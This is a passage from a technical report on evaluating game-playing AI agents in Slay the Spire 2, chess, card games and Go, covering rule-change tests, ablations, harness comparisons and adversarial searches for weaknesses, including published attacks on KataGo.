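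Language models also have trouble when researchers change a game's rules on purpose. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, generated variants of Solitaire and asked language models how a game would proceed under each. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) summarizes the result as good performance on known games and failure on rule variations. Extra training on some variants improved the models' answers on variants they had not seen in training, so practice with many sets of rules may teach a model to follow rules more generally. van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, tested six models on a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, and found that the models had difficulty applying the changed rules.

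Chess offers the best evidence on trained networks. High scores on familiar chess positions do little to show understanding. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) presents KinGPT, a small model that can only solve chess puzzles yet beats recent open chess-trained language models on beginner puzzles.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on about 525 million positions to copy the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. They first removed every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. On puzzles with these unusual sets, the network made a legal move 99.6% of the time and matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 100% and 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. In positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched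 Stockfish's first choice. The network's ability to make legal moves therefore carried over to unusual positions much further than its ability to choose good ones.

Full games showed a similar split. The network played in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish and finished third of six at ordinary chess. It finished fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and last at Horde, where its opponents ran a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. About 96% of the network's moves in Horde were legal.

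The network won 76 of 250 Horde games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Mészáros and colleagues find it surprising that it could win at all, and Black has a different goal than in ordinary chess. But capturing pieces, which helps Black in Horde, is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could win some of these games without adapting to the new goal. A rule change is a good test of adaptation only if playing as before would lead to the wrong move.

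### Card games made for testing

Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, try to prevent models from relying on memory by inventing the cards. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a two-player card game in which each side starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. The engine's code is public, but the researchers keep the 30 cards they use for evaluation private and can replace them if they leak. However, models receive descriptions of the cards when they play, so a company that hosts its own model could record those descriptions.

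The opponent chooses its moves by simulation. For each legal move, it plays the game to the end k times with random moves, then picks the move that wins most often. Raising k makes the opponent stronger. Across 17 language models, the average win rate fell from 35.8% at k = 1 to 13.1% at k = 5 and 2.5% at k = 1,000. These were mostly small or mid-sized models from 2025 and earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

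Alrashed and colleagues also measured how much practice could inflate a win rate. They trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 10,000 examples, including 2,000 from simulated expert games, and its win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. They take this as a sign that exposure to a game easily distorts results, but the model may also have learned to format its moves properly. Formatting alone can have a large effect, because TCG-Bench plays a random legal move when a model doesn't mark its move in the required way. Another model's win rate at k = 2 rose from about 20% to 33% when answers were read more leniently.

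TCG-Bench has no familiar version to compare with its new cards, so a low win rate could mean that the model relies on memory or that the game is hard. Its English and Arabic versions have identical rules, so comparing them tests the effect of changing only the words, but the reported results conflict. In the main comparison, Qwen3-32B wins 21.5% of games in English and 11.2% in Arabic at k = 5, while the full results in the appendix list 17.5% for both languages.

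MiniStS is closer to the game in question. Bateni and Whitehead wrote it as a simplified Python version of combat in the original *Slay the Spire*, and designed it so that cards can change the rules during a fight. After Image, for example, gives the player 1 block every time they play a card for the rest of the fight. An agent has to judge whether such a rule will help and then adjust how it plays. After Image makes cards that use little energy more valuable, because each one also gives block.

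In MiniStS, Bateni and Whitehead built each card from small actions, such as dealing damage or drawing a card. Lasting effects are pieces of code that run when a particular event happens. For example, when an attack deals damage, the code for Vulnerable increases the amount by 50%, and a tester could change this to doubling by editing one number. MiniStS can generate a card's text from its effects, so the description stays accurate after a change, and testers can supply their own text to rename things. All four versions of the names-by-rules design would therefore be easy to build.

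MiniStS comes with a random agent, one that looks ahead by simulation, and a language model that receives the rules as text. Bateni and Whitehead present the tool without reporting win rates for these agents. The look-ahead agent would find the combination of Bash and Strike as soon as someone edited the multiplier, because it runs the updated rules. MiniStS simulates only single fights and leaves out each character's special mechanics, so it can test play within a fight but not deck-building.

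### Building a set of variants

Testers should change one rule at a time. If they double Vulnerable and halve block together, they can't tell which change an agent missed. The change also has to affect decisions. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* mentions reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get three in a row loses. This is a good change for a test because the move players have practised most now loses the game.

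Next, testers collect positions and find the best move in each under both rules. A program can list every play in the Bash position, but a longer fight needs a solver that searches several turns ahead and averages over possible draws. It is safest to drop positions in which two moves are almost equally good. Testers then sort the rest by whether the best move changes between the two rules, and keep plenty of both kinds. The Bash position supplies both, since the best move changes at 18 to 20 HP and stays the same at 17 and 21.

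Testers also have to decide how the agent will learn about the change. They can state it in the text a language model reads. In Chen and Xie's text interface, for instance, they could edit the sentence that describes Vulnerable. They would also have to remove any stored notes or wiki pages that give the old rule, or the test would partly measure which source the model follows.

Testers can also let the agent discover the rule. The description might say only that Vulnerable increases attack damage, so the agent has to notice that a Strike deals 12. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design for chess and other games. It gives pieces hidden rules of movement, asks models to infer them from play, and has GPT-4o judge whether each proposed rule matches the real one. In *Slay the Spire*, testers could count how many practice fights an agent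 needs before it starts attacking enemies with 18 to 20 HP. A trained network would need further training to discover the rule, so testers would count how many decisions that training takes.

Testers need to measure how often an agent picks the best move where the rule change matters and, separately, where it doesn't. An agent that scores 10% where the change matters and 95% where it doesn't is ignoring the change. If it scores 60% and 40%, the change has disrupted its play generally. Testers need both measurements for the ordinary game as well, because an agent that can't find the best move under the old rule will probably miss it under the new one.

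Single decisions also take much less time to test than runs. By the same formula as for win rates, it takes about 39 positions per agent to distinguish one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 50%. In Chen and Xie's tests, a run took a language model a median of 395 decisions and 2.2 hours. At that speed, 78 positions would take under half an hour. The positions should come from several different situations, since 39 copies of the Bash position with slightly different numbers would mostly repeat one test.

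Full runs are still necessary because the new rule should also affect deck-building. If Vulnerable doubles damage, cards that apply it become more valuable, and an agent that understands this should take them more often. The rule can also make the game harder, because some enemies apply Vulnerable to the player. The win rate therefore needs a control for difficulty, such as a similar agent trained under the new rule.

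### People slip too

Someone who has played *Slay the Spire* for 500 hours might well read that Vulnerable now doubles damage and, ten minutes later, calculate an attack's damage with the old 50% bonus. Nobody would conclude that this person doesn't understand the game, so it seems unfair to conclude that about an agent that makes the same mistake.

The chess results give this objection some support. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network did clearly worse at Chess960 than at ordinary chess. Against people and programs on the website Lichess, its standing fell only slightly, from above 48.5% of players at ordinary chess to above 42.9% at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, unlike Stockfish, also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides.

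A few wrong moves after a rule change are therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't understand the game. Its later behaviour is more informative, because a person who slips can usually state the new rule when asked, recognises the mistake when someone points it out, and makes it less often with practice. Testers can check for this in a language model by asking it for the rule, showing it the result of its move, and giving it similar positions later with its notes intact. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in *farmers* looks like a slip by this standard, since it could identify the missing rules when asked. That interpretation would be much less convincing if it had kept applying those rules after being corrected.

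Forgetting the new rule under pressure can't explain the failure of a trained network that receives the same input under both rules, because the network never received the new rule. Its failure shows only that what it learned depends on the old multiplier. For a fairer test, developers would first have to retrain it with the multiplier as an input.

The best way to set a reasonable standard is to give experienced players the same positions, the same statement of the new rule and the same chance to practise. If they choose correctly 85% of the time at first and 98% after ten fights, an agent that starts at 80% and improves at a similar rate is adapting about as well as they do. TCG-Bench has no human results yet, so nobody knows whether people would do better with its unfamiliar cards.

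## Removing information and components to see what the agent relies on

An ablation removes information or part of the agent to test what the agent relies on. If an agent wins 60% of its runs with enemy intents in its input and 20% without them, it relies on the intents for many of its wins. If it wins 60% in both cases, it either ignores the intents or gets the same information from elsewhere in its input.

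A network's input has a fixed layout, so testers who remove a piece of information have to put something in its place, usually a zero. But a damage figure of 0 normally means that a card does no damage, so a network trained on real damage figures may at first treat every attack as useless. Its win rate would then collapse because the input is false, even if the network could learn to play without the figures.

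Testers can reduce this problem by training the network further after the removal, though the result then depends on how much extra training they allow. Training a new network without the input avoids the problem but requires a full training run for each removal.

### Four versions of one Ironclad network

Chen and colleagues tested AlphaDefect's Ironclad network by training it further. They took a copy saved after 0.60 billion decisions, when it was winning about a third of its evaluation runs, and continued training it in four separate branches for another 0.14 billion decisions each. The control branch continued unchanged. One branch trained without the identities of cards, relics and enemies, and another without the figures that the engine calculates. The last kept its full input but played only full runs, without the usual practice fights. Every branch played greedily on the same 1,000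 fresh seeds at 0.68 billion decisions and again at 0.74 billion.

| Branch | Win rate at 0.68 billion | Win rate at 0.74 billion | Difference from control at 0.74 billion | Runs reaching the third act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.9% | 57.3% | – | 85.4% |
| No identities | 0% | 0% | −57.3 points (−60.4 to −54.2) | 31.0% |
| No engine calculations | 43.0% | 49.0% | −8.3 points (−12.0 to −4.6) | 82.1% |
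| No combat practice | 50.8% | 58.1% | +0.8 points (−3.0 to +4.6) | 86.3% |

Chen and colleagues removed the identities by giving every card, relic, potion, power, enemy, enemy move, orb and event the same identifier, "unknown". This also hid the row of attributes that describes each one. The network still received all its numerical features, so its input showed that an attack would deal 8 damage but not that the attack was Bash.

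That network won none of its test runs and none of the 86,400 evaluation runs during its extra training, but it still reached the third act in 31% of test runs. Damage figures and HP totals are therefore enough to survive many of the earlier fights but not to build a winning deck, probably because the network could hardly tell the cards on offer apart.

The 0% win rate without card identities shows that the network relies on them, but not that it understands what the cards do. A person who understood the game perfectly would also lose if every card were blank, and so would an agent that had memorised one habit for each identifier. The test would have been more informative if the network had kept winning, because that would have shown that it used little knowledge of particular cards.

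The network also had a poor chance to adapt. It had already learned to depend on identities, and the extra training used the smaller learning rate and larger batches of late-stage training. After 0.14 billion decisions without identities, it reached the third act in 28% of evaluation runs. The original network, trained from scratch with identities, reached it in 57% after the same number of decisions. Nobody has trained a network without identities from the start, so how well one could play is unknown.

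### When only the embeddings go missing

The Ironclad test removed the learned embeddings and the attribute rows together, so it can't show which one the network needs. The Regent network may need its card and relic embeddings. It won 11 of 28 livestreamed runs (39%) when the packaging fault zeroed them and 117 of 151 (77%) after Chen and colleagues corrected the fault.

The Regent network won two runs in five without any chance to adapt, while the Ironclad network won none even after 140 million decisions in which to adapt. This is probably because the fault left the Regent network with more information. The fault didn't affect the identities of enemies, and it seems to have left the attribute rows intact. If so, much of the information the network needs about a card is in the attributes that its developers chose to list.

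This comparison is rough because it involves two characters, the runs used different seeds, and nobody planned it as a test. With only 28 runs, the Regent's true win rate with the fault could be from 24% to 58%.

The size of the embeddings seems to matter less than the information they carry. Embeddings account for 10.5 million of the 19.4 million parameters in AlphaDefect's Defect network. Haobo Huang's Silent network has 0.69 million parameters in its identifier embeddings, and it wins more often than AlphaDefect's Silent network on the same version of the game.

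### When the engine does the arithmetic

AlphaDefect's engine gives the network each card's modified damage and block, the HP cost of ending the turn, and a signal when an attack would kill. It also calculates how much HP, block and energy the player would have after each action. All of this information is available to a player, but providing it greatly reduces how much the network has to calculate.

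Suppose an enemy with 9 HP is Vulnerable, so the player's Strike deals 9 damage instead of 6. With the engine's help, the network receives the number 9 and a signal that the attack kills. Without that help, the network has to work out the damage from the card's base damage and the enemy's status, then compare it with the enemy's HP.

When Chen and colleagues set these figures to zero, the network at first lost almost every run. After further training it won 49.0% of runs, so the early losses didn't mean that it couldn't play without the engine's arithmetic. Its win rate was still 8.3 points below the control's, and this gap may well last, since it had grown from 4.9 points at the earlier test.

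The measured effect of removing an input also depends on which copy of the network's weights is tested. Chen and colleagues had planned to test a running average of the weights, which often plays better than the latest weights alone. But weights from before the removal still made up about a third of the average at the first test and a fifth at the second. With the average, the network without engine calculations looked 35.3 points worse than the control at the first test and 19.4 points worse at the second. Chen and colleagues switched to the latest weights after seeing these results. Choosing a measure after seeing the results is usually a bad sign, but the older weights in the average gave them a clear technical reason to switch, and the evaluations during training, which had always used the latest weights, agree with the smaller gap.

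The 49% result suggests that a network can learn to do some of the arithmetic itself or to play in a way that relies less on exact numbers. Most of the remaining loss came late in the run. Of the runs that reached the third act, the control won 67% and the network without calculations won 60%. Decks have more modifiers by then, so rough estimates may be wrong more often.

Testers could check whether the ablated network calculates damage or only estimates it by giving it pairs of positions that differ by a single hit point. Suppose the best move depends on whether an attack would kill a Vulnerable enemy. If the network attacks when the enemy has 9 HP and defends when it has 10, it has probably learned how the damage bonus works. The same choices by the ordinary network would be weaker evidence, because the game engine does the calculation for it.

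An agent can rely on the engine for arithmetic and still understand the game. The network still has to decide which cards to take and whether killing an enemy is worth more than saving HP. The ablations support this. The network without identities kept all the engine's calculations and won no runs, while the one without calculations still won about half its runs. The engine's arithmetic helps, but it accounts for a small part of AlphaDefect's wins.

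It could account for much more in *Balatro*, where most of the mechanics concern how scoring effects combine. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a bot by Jacopo Attolini in which GPT-6 Astra makes the strategic decisions and Python handles the numerical work. Attolini says the bot has repeatedly beaten what many players consider the game's hardest combination of settings, but he has backed away from saying that it does so reliably, and he gives no win rate. Someone could run the bot on the same seeds with and without the Python tools to see how many of its wins depend on them.

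### Exchanging combat play and deck-building

Testers can also replace a component with the matching part of another agent. Chen and Xie did this with their own networks and the search-based agent Spire Mentor. They split each agent into combat play and everything else, such as card choices, shops, rest sites and the route through the map. They tested all four combinations on the same 400 A10 seeds for each of two characters. The table gives the number of wins.

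| Character | Who decides outside combat | Spire Mentor's search in combat | Chen and Xie's network in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad | Spire Mentor | 67 | 22 |
| Ironclad | Chen and Xie's network | 52 | 41 |
| Regent | Spire Mentor | 18 | 2 |
| Regent | Chen and Xie's network | 70 | 55 |

With the Regent, Chen and Xie's choices outside combat lead to 52 more wins than Spire Mentor's when the search fights, and 53 more when the network fights. The search gets 15 more wins than the network with Chen and Xie's decks, and 16 more with Spire Mentor's. Spire Mentor is therefore the better fighter and the worse deck-builder. Deck-building makes the bigger difference, so Spire Mentor's 18 wins with the Regent are a poor measure of how well it fights.

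With the Ironclad, which agent makes better choices outside combat depends on which one fights. Spire Mentor's choices lead to 15 more wins than the network's when the search fights, but 19 fewer when the network fights. The 15-win gap alone could be chance, but the reversal probably isn't, because a swing of 34 wins would be unlikely if each set of decks suited both fighters equally (p is about 0.007, treating the four results as separate samples). Spire Mentor may build Ironclad decks that need precise play, which its search can provide and the network can't.

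Exchanging components has the same weakness as removing an input. Chen and Xie's network learned to fight with the kinds of decks it builds itself, so it may lose with Spire Mentor's decks because they are unfamiliar, even if they are good. Unfamiliar decks are less of a problem for the search because it simulates each fight. This makes the Regent result with the search more trustworthy. In that test, the network's decks won 70 runs, compared with 18 for Spire Mentor's own.

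Chen and Xie conclude that their networks are worse than search in combat but competitive with it elsewhere. Across both characters, when search replaced the network in combat, the agent won 83 seeds that the network had lost and lost 57 that the network had won (p = 0.034).

They also tried to give the networks the search's skill by training them to imitate its choices in the final boss fights. The Ironclad network's agreement with the search rose only from 45.7% to 50.0%, and the Regent's from 40.1% to 45.6%. The retrained networks also played worse. Starting from the same positions before the final bosses, they won 122 runs, while the old networks won 148. Chen and colleagues made four similar attempts with AlphaDefect and also failed to keep the gain from search. So far, both systems have lost the extra wins from search when playing without it.

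A win rate combines fighting and deck-building into one number. An agent may be good at one and poor at the other, and its card choices may reflect what it can play well more than what the cards can do. A test of whether an agent understands poison, for example, would have to check both whether it drafts poison cards at the right time and whether it uses them well in a fight.

### Which layers help a language model

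For language models, the components to remove are mostly parts of the harness. *AgenticSTS* builds each prompt from five layers: fixed instructions, state formats, game knowledge, past-run summaries and the advice library. Researchers can switch off some of these layers. The game knowledge covers cards, relics, events, enemies and their intents. The harness sorts the summaries by character, difficulty, act and type of enemy. Each piece of advice has a trigger that determines when it appears.

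Gemini 3.1 Pro played the Silent at A0 in five setups. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss beaten.

| Setup | Wins in 10 runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted prompt, no stored memory | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no stored memory | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and advice written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and advice from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
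| Full prompt, advice written by people, and past-run summaries | 6 | 82.1 |

The advice library was the only component that coincided with a clear rise in wins, and that rise could be due to chance. Adding summaries of past runs did not change the number of wins. The Decoder reports that the library doubles the win rate, which is a stronger claim than *AgenticSTS* makes.

None of the setups removes only the game knowledge layer. The restricted prompt filters out some knowledge and hints, but it also changes several other things. Removing this layer alone would be useful because the layer describes the game's mechanics. If the model played equally well without it, the model would have to know the rules already or work them out from the current state. The effect of advice is harder to interpret, since a model can follow a tip such as "save your energy for the second phase" without understanding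 why it works.

The model gets plenty of help even in the setup with no stored memory. A run includes a median of 67 strategic calls to the language model, while mechanical rules or a faster model handle roughly 500 other decisions, including some combat targets and map moves.

The same advice may not suit every model. *AgenticSTS* gave two other models the advice and summaries from Gemini's runs. Qwen's mean score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither won a run, and with five runs per setup, chance could explain both changes.

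Two open-source harnesses, STS2MCP and CharTyr, did much worse with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same difficulty and with the same character. Both send the model a growing chat log at every decision, and each lost all five of its runs. STS2MCP reached floor 17.6 on average and CharTyr floor 5.6, partly because CharTyr often produced invalid actions. CharTyr's early deaths are therefore not a good measure of how well Gemini understands the game. The chat log may not be the cause of the poor results, because the harnesses also differ in game patch, reasoning settings and the number of actions per call.

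### GPT-6 Astra in three setups

The largest unexplained difference between harnesses concerns the strongest models. Chen and colleagues cite a best win rate of 35% at A10 in SpireClimb, from Ou and Chen (2026), *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*. They don't name the model, but it was probably GPT-6 Astra, because Chen and Xie planned their own test of Astra around a rate of 34.7%. Astra lost all 11 games in their text interface and all eight in a smaller check, in which OpenAI's Codex agent controlled the live game from screenshots. All three tests used v0.107.1.

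| | SpireClimb | Text interface | Screenshot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result at A10 | up to 35% | 0 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| What the model sees | screenshots | text and numbered actions | screenshots |
| Outside help | the game's wiki | none | the wiki and the open internet |
| Memory | – | a short note and the last four action notes | session history without the older screenshots |
| Characters | – | a random draw from five | Defect only |

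If Astra's true win rate in the text interface were 35%, the chance of it losing all 11 games would be only about 1% (0.65¹¹ ≈ 0.009). Astra could still make progress through the interface, reaching the final bosses in five of those games and floor 34.5 on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost all 12 of its finished games in the same interface and reached only floor 12.4 on average.

The missing wiki could explain some of Astra's losses, because Astra often reached the final bosses and a page on how to fight them might have helped it win. But Astra had the wiki in the screenshot check and still lost every game. An agent with a true win rate of 35% would do that about 3% of the time. The check is weak evidence because nobody can replay the games to verify them, but if the result is right, access to a wiki isn't enough to produce a 35% win rate.

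Memory could also matter. In the text interface, Astra had to keep its plans for a run of about 50 floors in a note of at most 1,200 characters. If it forgot why it had taken a card, it might build a worse deck later. A model that controls the live game might also be able to save and load.

Chance could also explain part of the gap. The 35% is the best result among several models, so it may be partly luck, and its reliability depends on the number of runs. If it came from 7 wins in 20 runs, for instance, the true rate could be as low as 18%. An agent with that win rate would lose 11 runs in a row about 11% of the time.

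Ou and Chen present the SpireClimb results as evidence of rapid improvement in AI systems. Comparisons over time within SpireClimb can support that claim if the harness stays the same. Comparing a SpireClimb score with a score from another harness is much riskier, since the difference may have little to do with the models.

A direct test would have Astra play the same seeds through the text interface with and without the wiki. Telling a 35% win rate from a 10% one takes about 43 runs in each condition. Chen and Xie paid about $70 an hour to run eight games at a time, and a game took a median of 2.2 hours, so all 86 runs would cost roughly $1,700. Repeating both conditions with screenshots instead of text would show whether the input format matters, though those runs would cost more.

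The testers could also compare two versions of the wiki, one with only facts, such as what each card does and which moves each boss can make, and one that adds strategy guides. If the facts alone produced most of the extra wins, Astra had been missing information that it was able to use. If the extra wins came only with the guides, Astra would be relying on other players' conclusions about the game.

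## Hard seeds and replayed losing positions

A win rate averaged over ordinary seeds can hide a serious weakness. If a network mishandles a situation that comes up in one run in 200, and loses every such run because of it, its win rate falls by half a percentage point at most. A test on 1,000 seeds has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it would not detect the drop, and testers have to look for such weaknesses deliberately.

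In a two-player game, an opponent can do the looking. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go.

### How researchers beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses each move using a neural network and search.

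The researchers trained a second network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not read its weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, and as it began to win, the researchers moved it to later versions that searched more.

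The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it in danger, then captures the whole ring. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

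The adversary is a bad Go player that amateurs can beat. But human experts who studied the ring attack could consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help. Amateurs easily learn to judge whether a ring of stones is safe, but KataGo gets this wrong. A win rate from ordinary games would not have revealed this weakness, since KataGo plays far better than any human in those games.

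*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to add hand-written ring positions to KataGo's training, which its developer had already tried. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training against this program, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same attack.

Another adversary won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The trick relies on the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. KataGo trained under that rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. It still lost to the trick, so a network can have a rule in its input without taking proper account of it.

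The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it. The third defence was a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built on a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

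Each of the first two defences worked against the attacks it had trained on. A developer who repairs a weakness therefore has to test the repair with a new search for weaknesses as well as the old examples.

### Taking the opponent's place

In *Slay the Spire 2*, enemies follow set patterns with some random branches, and the game deals cards at random, so it doesn't target an agent's weaknesses as an opponent could. Testers have to look for those weaknesses themselves by choosing seeds or starting positions. An adversarial seed is a winnable seed that they choose because it is likely to expose a weakness.

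The second half of that definition is needed because seeds the agent loses are easy to find. According to Chen and Xie, a seed is a string of ten characters from an alphabet of 34, which gives about two quadrillion seeds. An agent that wins 77% of runs loses on more than 400 trillion of them. Finding a few of these shows nothing, because some may be impossible to win, and in many others the agent will have made sensible moves that happened to turn out badly.

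A seed also gives a tester less control than a Go opponent has. It fixes the map and the first offers, but what the agent meets later depends on its route and choices. Starting positions are easier to aim. The headless engines described earlier can return to a saved point in a run, so a tester can begin with a particular deck in front of a particular boss. The procedure is much the same for both:

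1. Propose a weakness, and write down which feature of a seed or position should trigger it, before looking at what the agent lost. For example, "the Silent network plays Shiv decks badly" predicts losses in positions where the deck has at least five Shiv cards.
2. Collect seeds or positions with that feature.
3. Confirm that they can be won, using a solver or another agent.
4. Replay each position several times with new hidden randomness, meaning a new draw order and new random enemy moves.
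5. Do the same with ordinary positions that match in floor, HP and general strength but lack the feature, and compare the results.

Ideas for the first step often come from where runs end, but the stage that ends the most runs isn't always the one where improvement would add the most wins. In greedy play, the two final bosses account for between 47% and 68% of the losses of each of AlphaDefect's six networks, which makes those fights look like the obvious place to search. Chen and Xie show how loss counts can mislead, using an example with two stages that an agent passes 60% and 50% of the time. Of 100 runs, 40 end at the first stage and 30 at the second. But raising the first stage's success rate by ten percentage points would increase wins from 30 to 35, while the same improvement at the second would increase them to 36.

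### Why lost seeds look harder than they are

The seeds that an agent lost are not necessarily harder than the ones it won. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of winning on every seed. It will lose about 400 of 1,000 seeds. If testers replay those 400 with fresh randomness, the agent will win about 240 of them, which is 60% again.

A replay is informative only if it keeps something fixed, such as the deck and HP before a boss, and redraws the rest. A greedy network that replays the same seed makes the same choices and loses in the same way, which makes the seed look unwinnable. If testers redraw everything from the first floor onwards, they have a new seed.

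The same error can make a new agent look like an improvement. Two nearby checkpoints of AlphaDefect's Defect network each win about 73 seeds in 100, and their results differ on 14. The later checkpoint therefore wins about 7 of the 27 seeds that the earlier one lost. A developer could report that the later checkpoint fixed 26% of the failures. But it also loses about 7 seeds that the earlier one won, so it is no stronger overall.

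In practice, some positions are harder than others, and replays can show by how much. If half of 1,000 positions give the agent a 90% chance of winning and the other half a 30% chance, its average win rate is still 60%, and it loses about 400 games. About 350 of those losses come from the harder half, so the agent wins only about 150 of the 400 replays, or 37.5%.

In general, a position with win chance p lands among the losses with probability 1 − p, and the agent then wins the replay with probability p. If μ is the average win chance and σ² is how much the chance varies between positions (its variance), then

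share of lost positions won on replay = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

With no variation, the share equals the ordinary win rate. The further it falls below that, the more the positions differ.

To identify hard positions, testers need to replay each one several times. Chen and colleagues replayed 2,100 of the Defect's third-act positions with eight new seeds each, to learn how well the network's estimates matched its real chances of winning. Even with eight replays, a position can look hard by chance. If the network had an 80% chance of winning from each of the 2,100 positions, it would still win three or fewer of the eight replays in about 20 of them. Testers should therefore pick hard positions using one set of replays and report results from another.

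### Replaying 241 lost Defect positions

In AlphaDefect's main test of the Defect, the greedy network lost 349 of 1,500 runs, 241 of them at the two final bosses. For each of these 241 runs, Chen and colleagues went back to the point just before the first of the two bosses, kept the deck, relics, potions and HP, and drew new random outcomes for both fights. Three players then attempted the same fights.

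| Player | Positions won | Share of 241 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect network, greedy | 98 | 40.7% |
| Defect network with search | 112 | 46.5% |
| Solver that knew the random outcomes | 191 | 79.3% |

The network won two in five replays of positions it had lost, so chance played a large part in many of the original losses. The lost positions were also worse than average. The network won 82.7% of all runs that reached the first final boss, and it would have won about the same share of the replays if every position had been equally good.

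Putting 82.7% and 40.7% into the formula gives a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points in the win chance between positions. About half of the variation in results then comes from the position the network arrives in, and the other half from what happens in the fights. This estimate is rough because the replays differed from real runs, for instance by always taking the first option for certain choices at the start of a fight. When the network made these choices itself, its win rate was 42.3%, which hardly changes the estimate. The networks also play somewhat worse in practice fights from saved positions than in full runs, which could make the positions look more different than they are.

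The solver's 79.3% is an unfair standard for even a good player, because the solver, a program called CombatSolver, received every coming draw and enemy move in advance and had up to two minutes per fight. For example, a player might be about to draw one of two cards, with equal chances, where one card wins only if the player attacks now and the other only if the player defends now. The solver knows which card is coming, so it always wins. The best possible player who can't see the draw pile wins half the time and loses the other half without making a mistake.

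So the solver's result shows that 191 of the redrawn fights could be won, but not that the network should have won them. The other 50 may also have been winnable, since the solver may have run out of time.

A fairer standard is a player with the same information as the network. AlphaDefect's own search has only that information, and it won 14 more positions than greedy play. When the network made the opening choices itself, the gain was larger, from 42.3% to 51.5%. Better play without foresight can therefore probably recover at least some of the losses, but it is unknown how much of the remaining gap a very strong player could close. The Fool's search gained only 2.8 points from seeing the true future, so foresight alone may explain little of that gap. The solver's advantage probably depends on combining foresight with a much deeper search.

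Chen and Xie ran a similar test with a different searching agent. They let Spire Mentor's search, which sees only what a player sees, take over from their Ironclad and Regent networks just before the final bosses. From 421 positions, the search won 138 runs and the networks won 112. The search won 52 runs that the networks lost and lost 26 that the networks won, for a net gain of 26. Counting only the 52 would double the apparent room for improvement, because the search won some of those runs only through better luck.

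### Mistakes from earlier acts

A run can end at the last boss because of a card choice made 30 floors earlier. To look for such mistakes, Chen and Xie took 125 runs lost at the final bosses and replayed each one 12 times from the start of the third act, making new decisions throughout. For 90 runs, none of the replays won. For 72, replaying only the boss fights with the same random outcomes never produced a win either. They conclude that the decisive errors usually come early, and that the decks from the first two acts couldn't beat both bosses.

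Twelve failures don't prove that a position is hopeless. If the network had a 20% chance of winning each time, it would still fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time. But it failed all 12 on 72% of the positions in this test, so its chance of winning most of them must have been well below 20%.

It is harder to say what caused that. The network that lost the runs also played the replays, so if it can't fight the last boss properly, it will lose with good decks as well as bad ones. Spire Mentor's extra wins show that this happens in some positions. The deck might also be weak because the game offered poor cards, which isn't an error. A stronger agent, replaying from the same points without knowing future events, would help separate these explanations. If it often won from the start of act three, the original network had played that act badly. If it also nearly always lost from there but won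 from the start of act two, the trouble began in act two.

The Defect replays seem to show the opposite because they come from a much stronger network. AlphaDefect's network won 40.7% of its lost positions without changing any cards, but it also wins about three-quarters of its runs, while Chen and Xie's networks win about one in twelve on average. A strong network usually reaches the last bosses with a deck that can beat them, so chance and combat play decide more of its losses, while a weak one often arrives with a deck that it can't win with. Researchers therefore have to measure where each agent makes its mistakes, even when most of the runs end in the same room.

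### Narrow strategies

A network can also be weak in positions it has learned to avoid. Chen and colleagues think AlphaDefect's Silent network rarely builds Shiv decks because, once it had learned one way to win, the alternatives looked worse and it stopped training on them. This weakness almost never hurts its results on ordinary seeds, because the network chooses its own cards. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones is similar, except that no opponent can force the Silent network to play Shivs.

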